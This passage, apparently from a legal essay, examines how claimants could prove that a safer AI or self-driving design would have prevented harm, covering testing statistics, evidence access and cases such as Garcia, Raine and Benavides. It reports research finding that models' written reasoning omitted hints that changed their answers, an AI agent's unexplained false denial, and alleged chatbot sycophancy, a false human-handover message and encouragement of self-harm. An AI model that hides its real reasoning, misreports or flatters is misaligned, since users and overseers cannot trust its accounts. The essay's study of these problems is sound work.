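In a longer conversation, the claimant would have replied differently to a different chatbot. Engineers who test self-driving software have a similar problem when they rerun a crash with a modified program. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020) deals with it by restarting the simulation only one reaction time before the failure, because an earlier start could change the whole scenario. A failure counts as avoidable if the modified software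 can still prevent it from that point.

An expert could also restart the conversation just before the dangerous answer. This works well for testing an output filter, which would have left the earlier answers unchanged unless it blocked one of them. For a retrained model, it tests only whether the new version could answer safely after the old version's earlier answers had already moved the conversation toward danger. The new version might have answered differently earlier, so that the conversation never reached that point.

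If the expert restarts the conversation at an earlier point, someone has to guess what the user would have typed. Suppose each reply from the alternative has a 5% chance of prompting a different message from the user. After 20 exchanges, the probability that the recorded messages still fit is 0.95²⁰, about 36%. After the hundreds of exchanges that a companion chatbot may have with one user, the probability is practically zero.

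The expert can have another model play the user and run the conversation many times. The result then depends on whether that model imitates the claimant well, which is doubtful if she was confused or in distress. A sensible compromise is to restart the conversation from both an early and a late point and report both results. If the alternative design does much better in both, the choice of starting point matters less.

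### How many tests are enough

A test set measures how a version behaves across many users' questions. It has to be large because dangerous answers are rare. If the true failure rate is *r*, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5% when *n* is about 3 / *r*, a result that statisticians call the rule of three. To be 95% confident that a chatbot fails less than once in 10,000 conversations, a tester needs about 30,000 trials with no failures. If one failure turns up, the tester needs about 47,000 trials in total.

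The same arithmetic shows that a small test with no failures proves little. The dosage chatbot gives 4 dangerous answers in 10,000, so a company that tried 1,000 questions would have a 67% chance of seeing none. It would need about 4,000 questions for an 80% chance of seeing at least one, the chance assumed earlier for the skipped test, and about 7,500 for a 95% chance. A claimant who argues that the company should have run a test therefore has to say how many questions a careful company would have asked.

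Comparing two versions takes even more trials. If the released chatbot fails 4 times in 10,000 trials and the fine-tuned one fails once, the apparent improvement could be luck. Two equally dangerous versions would produce a split at least that favourable to fine-tuning in almost one comparison in five. If the released version fails 40 times and the fine-tuned one 10 times in 100,000 trials each, luck is no longer a plausible explanation.

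The trials also have to be independent and realistic. A tester who asks 300 questions 100 times each gets 30,000 answers, but they are evidence mainly about those 300 questions. Testers who use trick questions to look for failures can show that a failure is possible, but their success rate is a poor estimate of how often ordinary users will encounter it.

Someone must also decide which answers are dangerous. If the company uses another AI model for this, and that model wrongly flags 1 safe answer in 1,000, it will produce about 10 false alarms in 10,000 conversations that contain at most 4 real errors. Pharmacists would have to check every flagged answer, and a sample of the others, before anyone could trust the count.

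### Removing one part or repeating the training

An expert can measure what one safeguard contributes by switching it off and leaving everything else unchanged, which researchers call an ablation. Ablations can mislead when safeguards overlap. If a chatbot has two filters that catch exactly the same dangerous answers, the rate of dangerous answers might be 3 in 10,000 with either or both filters on, and 4 in 10,000 with both off. Removing either filter alone changes nothing, so a company could argue that each is useless and then drop both. Changes can also seem harmless individually but cause trouble together, as may have happened with OpenAI's sycophantic update. An expert who suspects an interaction has to test combinations of parts.

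Removing a training step is harder than switching off a filter, because the company has to go back to a model it saved before that step and repeat all the later steps. Results also vary randomly between training runs, so experts repeat the new run with several random seeds.

Each training run then counts as one observation, however many questions the expert asks the resulting model. If five retrained models all turn out safer than the released chatbot, the expert can be 95% confident only that more than about 55% of such runs would produce a safer model. That is a weak guarantee for an engineer but still decent evidence in a civil case, especially if all five models are much safer.

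### Evidence from the training data and the weights

An expert might search the training data for the wrong dose. The parties disputed how to run such a search in the copyright lawsuit that the New York Times and other newspapers brought against OpenAI and Microsoft. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) report in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* that the court appears to have settled on matching web addresses and sequences of six words. Such a search can miss paraphrases, short excerpts and copies on other websites.

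Copying and causation also require different proof. Finding its article in the training data helps a newspaper a lot in proving copying. If the dosage claimant finds a web page with the wrong dose there, she has shown where the model could have learned it, but not that the model would have answered safely without that page. Other pages may contain the same mistake, or the model may have confused two drugs. Vetter and colleagues found that training on documents linked to a behaviour doesn't always produce it.

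An expert with access to the weights can strengthen or weaken a learned feature and see whether the dangerous answers become more or less common. This is better evidence than a plausible label for the feature because it tests cause and effect directly. The expert should also try random directions for comparison, because a strong enough push in almost any direction will change what a model writes. The company may not have been able to use the feature in a working product, so the experiment may be most useful for suggesting which version or filter to test next.

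### Field statistics

To find out how many users believe a wrong dose and take it, an expert needs records of real use, because laboratory tests can't show this. Ideally, the records come from a period when the company randomly assigned users to different versions, which makes the groups comparable, including in how vulnerable their users are.

Comparing results from before and after an update gives much weaker evidence, because the users, their questions and the publicity may all have changed at the same time. Small numbers also make it hard to rule out chance. If injuries fall from 20 a year to 15 after the company adds the filter, a drop at least that large would happen by chance about one time in four even if the filter did nothing.

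Records can also cover an unrepresentative group of people. According to Cen and colleagues, public reporting indicates an error rate of roughly 90% for nH Predict, UnitedHealth's forecasting tool. But the similar figure in the lawsuit covers only the few patients who appealed, and they may have had the strongest cases. That figure is a good reason to investigate the tool, but a court can't use it to determine how often the tool was wrong about everyone else.

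### Waymo's reconstructed crashes

The most developed example of replaying accidents comes from self-driving cars. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) used a simulator to rebuild fatal crashes between human drivers and other road users in the part of Arizona where Waymo operated. They then replaced one human driver at a time with Waymo's driving software. All the researchers worked for Waymo, which has an interest in the result.

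The 72 crashes produced 91 simulations. The software replaced the driver who initiated the crash in 52 of them and the driver who had to respond in the other 39. Waymo reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the initiating driver and 82% when it replaced the responding driver. Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) adds that the software avoided every crash or made it less severe, except when another vehicle hit the software's vehicle from behind.

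The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the software avoided those 52 crashes simply by obeying the rules of the road (Claims Journal, 2021). One of the human drivers, for example, had run a red light, and the software didn't. This shows that the software would not have caused the same crashes. But negligence law compares a defendant with a careful person, and the people in this comparison had just driven very badly.

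Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, made the fairer comparison with a model of an alert human driver who keeps watching the road. In 16 conflicts, Waymo's software removed 93% of the risk of serious injury and the model driver removed 84%. The software therefore left about 56% less risk than the model driver (7% compared with 16%). That is still a clear advantage, but it rests on a small number of conflicts and again on the company's own simulations.

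*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) acknowledges that such simulations predict what could have occurred and cannot establish exactly what would have. Other drivers might misread an automated car or react to it differently than they did to a human driver. The paper suggests giving each simulated event a range of outcomes with probabilities, to reflect the different things people might do.

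Newer simulators try to model those reactions. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) presents CrashSim, which simulates drivers as they form an intention, notice the danger, respond to it and collide. Its crashes resemble real ones more closely than those generated by competing methods. This makes it useful for testing driving software, but a realistic set of crashes doesn't show what one particular driver would have done. Reconstructing a conversation is even harder, because there is no equivalent of the physical laws that govern a skidding car for predicting what a worried parent will type next.

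### Can an explanation replace an experiment?

An expert who can't run these tests may offer an explanation of the dangerous answer instead. Many such explanations are post-hoc, which means a separate method produces them after the event, for example by estimating which words in the question most influenced the answer. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) collects evidence that they can be inaccurate, change when the input changes slightly, and make a biased system look fair. When two methods disagree, data scientists have no reliable way to choose between them, and they tend to prefer explanations that match their intuitions.

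In a lawsuit, each side would prefer the explanation that helped its case, and Mahale's conflicting analyses of GPT-2 suggest that both sides could often find one. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau raised similar doubts in 2022. Lenders must give accurate reasons when they refuse someone credit, and the bureau warned that explanations based on "approximate models" of the lender's system may not be accurate enough.

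Modern chatbots often write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can omit something that changed the answer. In the 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, and looked at the cases in which the hint changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Explanations that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a juror shouldn't take length as a sign that an explanation is complete.

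Both models were old by late 2026, and newer ones may do better on this test. But the AI agent whose false denial OpenAI couldn't explain in October 2026 was recent, so the problem remains.

A model's stated reason can still suggest what to test. If the dosage chatbot's reasoning treats the patient as an adult although the question mentioned a child, an expert can state the child's age more prominently and rerun the question. If the dangerous answers stop, the change in behaviour is the evidence, whether or not the stated reason accurately described how the model reached its original answer.

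### Getting access to the evidence

Many of these experiments would cost the company little, but no one else can run them. Cen and colleagues find that lawsuits over AI often stall or settle before trial because the claimant has to justify her request for access with facts that she could learn only through access, and the company doesn't have to help until she has justified it. They call this problem the "privatization of proof". It can involve seven resources: models, data, documentation, usage logs, expertise, computing power and infrastructure. The last three get less attention, but a copy of the weights is of little use to a claimant who has no computers to run them on.

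The longest record of such disputes concerns TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA samples for criminal trials. Cen and colleagues examined all 24 proceedings in which the parties fought over its source code and found that courts declined to order disclosure in 21. In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California appeals court reasoned that published descriptions of the method and existing validation studies were enough. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey court disagreed, noting that TrueAllele's developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed validation studies.

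The defence in *Pickett* could also point to a rival program called FST. FST's code could be inspected only because an earlier court had ordered its release, and the inspection revealed that the program left out some of the DNA data. The published method did not mention this omission, which was later shown to make suspects look guiltier. This is a strong argument for looking beyond a system's description. But reading the source code is less useful for a chatbot, since most of its behaviour depends on the weights, so the dosage claimant would gain more from permission to run the chatbot.

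Sometimes the evidence no longer exists. A company may have replaced the model that caused the injury and may find it costly or impossible to restore. In *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024), an applicant challenged a visa refusal, but the immigration authorities deleted the spreadsheets from their processing tool every day. Privacy is another obstacle. When the newspapers asked for ChatGPT's logs, OpenAI objected on behalf of its users. In 2025 the court ordered it to keep the logs, including chats that users had deleted. Courts can penalise a party that destroys evidence, but a penalty doesn't make it possible to rerun the lost model. A claimant's lawyer should therefore ask the company, immediately after the injury, to save the model version, its settings and the conversation.

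Even a company that grants access can make it burdensome. OpenAI gave the newspapers two virtual machines on which to search its training data. After they had spent more than 150 hours on the work, all their programs and results on one machine disappeared. The newspapers blamed OpenAI's engineers, and OpenAI blamed improper use of the machine. The newspapers then asked OpenAI to confirm or deny a list of facts about its data, which OpenAI described as nearly 500 million separate requests.

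### A three-part test for disputes over access

Cen and colleagues propose a test that judges could apply to such disputes. In the first step, the judge rejects the request for access if the claimant could prove her case without it, or couldn't prove her case even with everything the company has. This step works well for inherently inscrutable systems. If the dosage company itself can't find out why its model gave the dangerous dose, there is no point in ordering it to explain. But anyone with the company's resources could run the two versions and compare them, so a request to do that would go forward.

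Second, the judge compares how much the requested access would benefit the claimant with the risk it would pose to the company. The ratio of benefit to risk must be at least as high as for the minimum access needed to reproduce the elements of her claim. Benefit means roughly what it would cost her to obtain the equivalent herself, and risk includes both the size and the likelihood of the company's loss. In the following example, the minimum access is permission to send questions to the chatbot.

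| Request | Benefit to the claimant | Expected loss to the company | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending questions to the chatbot | $100 million | $10,000 | 10,000 |
| A copy of the weights | $120 million | $10 million | 12 |
| Usage logs without names | $1 million | $1,000 | 1,000 |

The judge would refuse the weights, which seems right if the plaintiff doesn't need them. But the judge would also refuse the logs, even though disclosing them would do the company very little harm and the plaintiff may need them to build a realistic test set. This happens because the minimum is so harmless to the company that hardly anything else can match its ratio. A judge could avoid this by defining the minimum more generously. Causation is an element of negligence, so the minimum should arguably include whatever the plaintiff needs to compare the released chatbot with a safer one.

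Third, the company may offer a substitute that serves the same purpose at less risk, such as running her expert's tests under supervision. It may even withhold the evidence and accept an adverse inference, which allows the jury to assume that the evidence would have hurt its case.

The parties may separately dispute the cost of the tests. Cen and colleagues describe *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, an employment case with evidence on backup tapes that were expensive to search. The court had the company search a sample first, to see whether the tapes were worth the expense, and later made the claimant pay part of the cost. A judge in the dosage case could similarly order a replay of 200 runs before deciding whether anyone should pay for five new training runs.

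### What the Trivago case offers as a model

The Australian regulator's case against Trivago shows how much tests of an algorithm's behaviour can establish. The court restricted who could see the company's trade secrets, and each side called an expert on the ranking algorithm. Snoswell and colleagues write that the regulator's expert managed without full access, but SCL's *The Deceptive Algorithm in Court* (2020) reports that both experts had confidential access to the algorithm. By SCL's account, the judge still relied mainly on the results of test queries.

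The opposing experts agreed that in 66.8% of listings, Trivago's algorithm gave the top position to an offer that was not the cheapest. Their disagreement about why it did so produced hundreds of pages of argument. They disputed how much the hotels' payments to Trivago had influenced this, although even Trivago's own expert ranked the payments as the second most important factor. In 2022 the court ordered Trivago to pay A$44.7 million.

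Snoswell and colleagues conclude that lawyers and technical experts can overcome opacity by working closely together, but that this takes deep expertise and will probably be expensive. They want regulators to make AI companies document their systems in advance. Their paper, which Dela Cruz summarises, also covers negligence and unsafe products.

The dosage claimant has a harder task than the regulator had. The regulator only had to compare the algorithm's results with Trivago's promise. It did not have to show what a better algorithm would have done for any particular traveller. A negligence claimant also has to test an alternative, and she rarely has a regulator's budget.

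### Getting the evidence admitted

Even a well-designed experiment can influence a jury only if the court admits testimony about it. In American federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires an expert's testimony to help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable methods and apply those methods reliably to the case. Since a 2023 amendment, the rule has expressly required the party offering the expert to show that these conditions are more likely than not met.

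In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court said that a judge assessing a method can consider whether other people can test it and have done so, whether it has passed peer review, how often it gives wrong results, what standards govern its use, and whether other experts in the field accept it. Some states instead follow the older *Frye* test, which depends mainly on acceptance by experts in the field.

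A replay should do well under either test, because the company's expert can repeat it and the margin of error is easy to calculate. The parties would mainly dispute whether the log and settings were complete. An account of the model's learned features is easier to challenge. Its error rate is unknown because nobody knows a large model's true features and so can't check the account against them.

A related problem arises when someone offers an AI system's output as evidence without an expert. The dosage company might, for example, submit a printout of another chatbot's opinion that fine-tuning would have made no difference. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) carries the abstract of a forthcoming article by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin. He thinks the existing rules can deal with experts who rely on AI tools, but that no rule squarely stops an ordinary witness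 from testifying about what ChatGPT concluded.

Federal rule-makers tried to close this gap with a proposed Rule 707, which would apply the standards of Rule 702 to such output. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) redrafted it after mixed public comments. The new draft would ordinarily require a party to have an expert explain how the AI system reliably produced the evidence, though a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances.

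Under the draft's explanatory note, if nobody can explain how an AI system reached its result, the judge should usually find that its method has not been shown to be reliable. But a party could "overcome the problem of inexplicability" if an expert described the system's training and if validation studies showed a low error rate. The rule would cover AI output used as proof, not whether a chatbot was defective. Still, the drafters accepted that measured performance can sometimes replace an explanation, and the dosage claimant would ask a court to accept the same thing.

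The proposal may never become law. The Advisory Committee held it back in May 2026 to consult technical experts first. The committee above it also declined to act in June, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimates that any version is more than three years from taking effect, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. For now, the safest course for either side is to have an expert run the tests and defend them under Rule 702.

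## How courts have handled claims about AI design so far

By early December 2026, no reported trial or appeal had decided whether a generative AI model (one that produces text, images or other content) should have had a reasonable alternative design. The most similar case to reach a jury was about a car. Most of the chatbot lawsuits are still at an early stage, and one side's account can easily be mistaken for a court's finding.

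An American lawsuit begins with a complaint, which contains only allegations. The defendant can ask the judge to dismiss it. In ruling on the pleadings, the judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim. A verdict is the jury's decision after hearing the evidence, and a higher court may still overturn it. A settlement ends the case without anyone deciding who was right.

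| Case | Stage reached | What the claimants object to |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Ruling on the pleadings (May 2025), then a reported settlement (January 2026) | No age check, human mannerisms, no way to exclude indecent content |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* and related cases | Allegations and OpenAI's answer | Stored memory, flattery, conversations that continued despite signs of danger, rushed testing |
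| *Benavides v. Tesla* | Verdict (August 2025), which the trial judge upheld and Tesla appealed | No limit on where drivers could use Autopilot, no camera watching the driver, no braking for hazards beside the lane |
| First Los Angeles social media trial | Verdict (2026) | Autoplay, recommendations and similar features |
| Eight states' suits against OpenAI | Allegations (October 2026) | Claims that ChatGPT was safe, use of children's data |

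### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, along with its two founders and Google, over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) recounts these allegations. Sewell began using the app in April 2023, when he was 14, and mostly talked to characters from *Game of Thrones*. Over the following months he spent more time alone and quit his basketball team, and a therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after a last exchange with one of the characters.

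Some of her complaints were about what the characters had said, including sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. She also complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, had no way to report problems, and did not let users exclude indecent content. Its characters, she said, wrote "Uhm" and appeared to pause while typing, and many insisted that they were real people. Each of these complaints about the app implies an alternative design, such as an age check or a character that identifies itself as software.

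The court treated the app as a product for claims about its design, "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". It reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". That link was enough at a stage when the judge had to read the complaint generously, but it would have been hard to prove at trial. Until August 2024 the app was rated for ages twelve and over, so an age check that enforced the rating would have let a 14-year-old in. Garcia would have had to argue for a higher limit, and perhaps for a check that a determined teenager couldn't get past.

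Her negligence claim survived too. The company argued that it had no special relationship with her son and therefore no duty to protect him. The court found it enough that releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control. According to the complaint, the founders had wanted to release an earlier chatbot, LaMDA, when they worked at Google in 2021. Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies, and some of its employees worried that users would read too much meaning into a model's text. A plaintiff can use allegations like these to support foreseeability without explaining the model's weights.

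The defendants also argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the lawsuit. The judge was "not prepared" to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that stage, because the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model should qualify. She dismissed only Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. According to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the court refused in July 2025 to certify the ruling for an early appeal.

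News organisations reported in January 2026 that the parties had agreed to settle. No jury therefore decided whether any of the missing features would have saved Sewell, and no expert had to explain to jurors why the characters wrote what they did. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, predicted that the ruling would encourage more lawsuits but thought such early wins might offer false hope, and the settlement doesn't show whether he was right.

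### Whether software is a product

Strict liability for defective products applies only to products, and the Restatements were written with physical objects in mind. Section 402A of the second Restatement gives examples, such as a car, a water heater and a chair, but doesn't define the term. The third Restatement defines a product as "tangible personal property" and adds other things, such as electricity, when people distribute and use them similarly enough. The Florida order collects decisions on both sides.

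| Decision | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Watters v. TSR* (1990) | Dungeons & Dragons literature | No strict liability for words or pictures |
| *Wilson v. Midway Games* (2002) | A video game that allegedly inspired a stabbing | Not a product, because the harm came from expressive ideas |
| *James v. Meow Media* (2002) | Games, films and internet content that allegedly led to killings | The ideas in them are not products |
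| *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022) | A ride-hailing app that allegedly distracted a driver | Product |
| *Jacobs v. Meta* (2023) | Facebook as a platform that connects people | More like a service |
| Federal social media litigation (2023) | Functions of social media platforms | Similar enough to physical goods to support product claims |

Many of these decisions can be reconciled. The Lyft app allegedly distracted the driver regardless of what ideas it contained, while the video game allegedly caused harm through its story. Courts disagree more sharply about social media, although the *Jacobs* court did not consider whether Facebook's recommendation algorithms might be products on their own. The Florida order also cites a recommendation to treat the dating app Grindr as a product, but the parties ended that case before any judge had adopted it.

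A chatbot is harder to classify, since most of the harm it does comes through words. The dosage claimant could argue that the company designed a health chatbot without an output filter, which sounds like a complaint about a product. The company could answer that a filter only controls information, so she is suing over an idea, the wrong number of tablets. Her argument seems stronger. A program that miscalculates a dose for a particular patient is closer to a faulty measuring instrument than to a fantasy story, and correcting it doesn't require suppressing an opinion. But a court that drew a very strict line between design and expression could disagree.

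In October 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It argued that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, reads *Garcia* as confirming that courts are extending their focus on design from social media to AI systems, which is a strong claim to base on one trial court's ruling on the pleadings. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) considers it unclear whether strict liability applies to language models, and expects negligence claims to depend on causation.

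If a court decides that an AI system is not a product, the claimant can still sue for negligence, but she loses the benefit of design-defect rules such as California's shifting burden of proof.

### Raine and the other ChatGPT cases

The parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged and assisted their 16-year-old son's suicide and that OpenAI had rushed the model's safety tests. According to the law firm Tyson & Mendes, they called his death the "predictable result of deliberate design choices", including features meant to make users psychologically dependent.

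The parents also make a simpler allegation, which may be their most promising. They say OpenAI's systems detected how serious Adam's conversations were but did not end them (Fortune, 2025). If the records support this, the court would not have to decide whether better software would have detected the danger. The parents would still have to show that ending the conversations, or bringing in a person, would probably have prevented his death.

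OpenAI denies this. In its November 2025 answer, it said that a full reading of the chats shows ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)). According to OpenAI, Adam told the chatbot that he had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. OpenAI also maintains that it tested the model thoroughly.

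Both sides can use the figure of 100. It suggests that a safeguard existed and worked repeatedly, but also that the system detected a user in danger 100 times and continued the conversation. Jurors might ask what a careful company would have done by the twentieth detection.

The evidence on whether a safeguard would have saved a boy with his history is better than in many cases, because the conversations survive. OpenAI (2025) reports that it gave transcripts to the court under seal, and that in December 2025 the family chose to keep only some of them sealed. An expert could rerun parts of the conversations on a version of the system with stricter safeguards.

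In February 2026 a judge joined *Raine* with eleven other cases over the Raine family's objection. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) also paused the cases, including any challenges to the complaints, until a new judge took charge. By July there were about two dozen suits. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reports that the claimants' lawyers expected 50 or more and that the litigation could last for years. KQED's 1 December report, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, describes families who were still finding out whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

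When the claimants' lawyers asked for the cases to be joined, they listed the features they blamed: a persistent memory that stores intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, sycophancy, a tendency to prolong conversations, and availability at all hours. An engineer can switch off the memory or restrict the hours of service, but sycophancy comes largely from training and, as OpenAI's April 2025 update suggests, may have no single cause. An expert would therefore have to test sycophancy differently from memory or availability.

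One of the joined cases concerns Zane Shamblin, who was 23. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), his parents allege that ChatGPT displayed a message about handing him over to a human, did not connect him to anyone, and continued the conversation. OpenAI could have provided a real handover or blocked the false message, so the remedy is easy to specify. It is much less clear whether talking to a person would have changed the outcome.

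The federal case *Lyons v. OpenAI* arose after Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself. The claimants allege that ChatGPT fed his delusions. In April 2026 the judge refused to dismiss or pause the case in favour of a similar one in state court, Courthouse News reported. The ruling addressed which court should hear the dispute, not whether ChatGPT's design was defective.

### Benavides v. Tesla

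A jury has ruled on the design of an AI-assisted car, though not on the design of a generative model. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using its Autopilot driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone, bent down to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour (Insurance Journal (2026)). The car hit a parked SUV, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

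U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which business groups filed in support of Tesla, describes three technologies that the claimants said the car should have had. Geofencing would have prevented McGee from using Autopilot on that road, a camera would have monitored whether he was paying attention, and automatic braking would have responded to obstacles outside the car's lane. The claimants also objected to Tesla's warnings.

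The judge had already brought up Tesla's advertising in the opinion that sent the case to a jury. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment Opinion*, the judge mentioned a 2016 commercial in which Tesla used footage it had staged and told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons.

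In August 2025 the jury returned a $243 million verdict against Tesla, including $200 million in punitive damages. The jury found McGee primarily responsible for the accident, a finding that the Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) stresses in arguing against the punitive award. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 because the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending that summer.

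The Chamber's brief argues that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash, that the three technologies were not standard at the time, and that braking for objects beside the road would have made cars stop for phantom threats and be rear-ended. Florida law judges a design by what was known when the company made the product, so the first two points could matter on appeal. But a technology can be feasible before it is customary, as radios were for the tugs in *The T.J. Hooper*.

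The brief's most interesting point is that McGee might have crashed even with Autopilot unavailable, because he was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's assistance features. The claimants' best reply on causation is that he would not have looked for his phone at that speed if he hadn't trusted the car. Whether a warning from the camera would have helped depends on its timing. At 62 miles per hour a car covers about 90 feet a second, so a warning half a second before the intersection would have come too late, but one five seconds earlier might have been enough.

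Engineers can investigate all of this by reconstructing the crash. They need to know when a camera would have detected McGee's head going down and how the brakes would have responded, but not what each part of the car's neural network had learned. *Benavides* is therefore a good example of a claim that succeeded on design features, though we can't tell from the verdict alone how the jurors decided that the missing technology mattered.

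### The social media verdict

In 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. Her lawyers blamed features such as autoplay, which starts the next video automatically, and recommendations that keep users watching, while Meta blamed her difficult family life.

A company can turn autoplay off. A recommendation system is more like the dosage chatbot, because a trained model chooses what each user sees and its makers may be unable to explain a particular choice. The jurors could still consider whether the companies should have used the recommendation system on children in that way. Because the claim was for negligence, they did not have to find a reasonable alternative design for the system itself.

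It was the first of several test trials, called bellwethers, which help the parties estimate what thousands of similar claims are worth. In August 2026 a lawyer for the next two claimants asked the judge to combine their trials, and a lawyer for Meta objected that they were "fundamentally different cases" (Law360's *Social Media Cos. Fight Bid To Merge 2 Bellwether Trials In LA*). The objection is partly tactical but also reasonable, because the same autoplay feature affects different teenagers' health differently.

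A group of states sued Meta, alleging that it intentionally designed addictive products. A federal judge mostly refused both sides' requests to decide the case without a trial (Law360, *Meta Social Media Addiction MDL Headed For August Trial*). Meta settled with state attorneys general in August.

### The attorneys general suits

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. Florida had sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight states filed separately but used the same outside lawyers and many identical passages. Nine state courts may now consider much the same claims.

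The states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children. Their examples include encouragement of violence, suicide and delusions, dangerous medical advice, and poor tax advice. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. As evidence about the company's conduct, they cite insufficient testing, an unfulfilled promise to devote more computing power to safety research, guardrails that are easy to get around, and warnings from whistleblowers. Iowa adds a separate claim over the testing of autonomous agents.

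A claim of deception is easier to prove than the dosage claimant's case in one respect, because the states can try to prove that a safety claim was false without showing that a different chatbot would have spared a particular child. They can compare what OpenAI told parents with what ChatGPT did, much as the Australian regulator compared Trivago's rankings with its advertising. But winning such a case would not prove an injured family's claim. A mother could establish that OpenAI exaggerated ChatGPT's safety and still have to show that she would have kept her son away from it had she known. Garcia alleged exactly that in her claim over missing warnings.

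### Why claimants attack features and conduct

In these cases, claimants mostly complain about things a witness can describe, such as a missing age check, a stored memory or a rushed test. None of the decisions so far has required anyone to explain how a model's weights produced a particular answer.

Claimants probably avoid the weights partly because no one can explain them, but that doesn't fully account for their approach, since the social media claimants attacked autoplay, which is easy to explain. The law gives claimants other reasons to focus on functions. Courts are more willing to call something a product when the complaint is about its functions, and such a complaint is less open to the argument that the company was only publishing speech. The same lawyers have also brought this approach from social media to AI. The Social Media Victims Law Center, founded in 2021 to sue social media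 companies, represents claimants in the coordinated ChatGPT cases.

Some claims don't fit the pattern, including the complaint about sycophancy and a lawsuit of October 2026 that closely resembles the dosage case. In that lawsuit, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). They say it was effectively practising medicine without a licence. The parents are challenging the answer itself, but the obvious alternative is still an outer restriction that anyone can understand. The chatbot could refuse to plan the withdrawal of such medicines and tell the user to see a doctor.

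A claimant who challenges design features can survive a motion to dismiss, as happened in *Garcia*. She can then demand test reports, logs and perhaps permission to run the model, and the company faces more pressure to settle. A claimant who starts by alleging a flaw somewhere in the weights might never obtain the evidence to identify it.

### A risky feature may have made no difference

The hardest part of the proof is showing that a different design would have prevented the particular harmful answer. Suppose experts simulate 1,000 long conversations with distressed users, and a chatbot endorses a plan for self-harm in 30 of them with persistent memory and in 24 without it. If a larger test confirmed the difference, the memory would be a real danger, and a company with millions of users might well be careless to keep it on. Yet the minimum probability that switching it off would have prevented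 a given harmful answer is only 6 in 30. The claimant would need more specific evidence, such as a log in which the chatbot brings up an intimate detail from an earlier conversation and uses it to encourage her.

The records can also rule out a feature as a cause. Stored memory cannot have influenced someone's first conversation, even if it is dangerous in general. Availability at all hours is unlikely to have mattered to a person who used the chatbot only in the afternoon.

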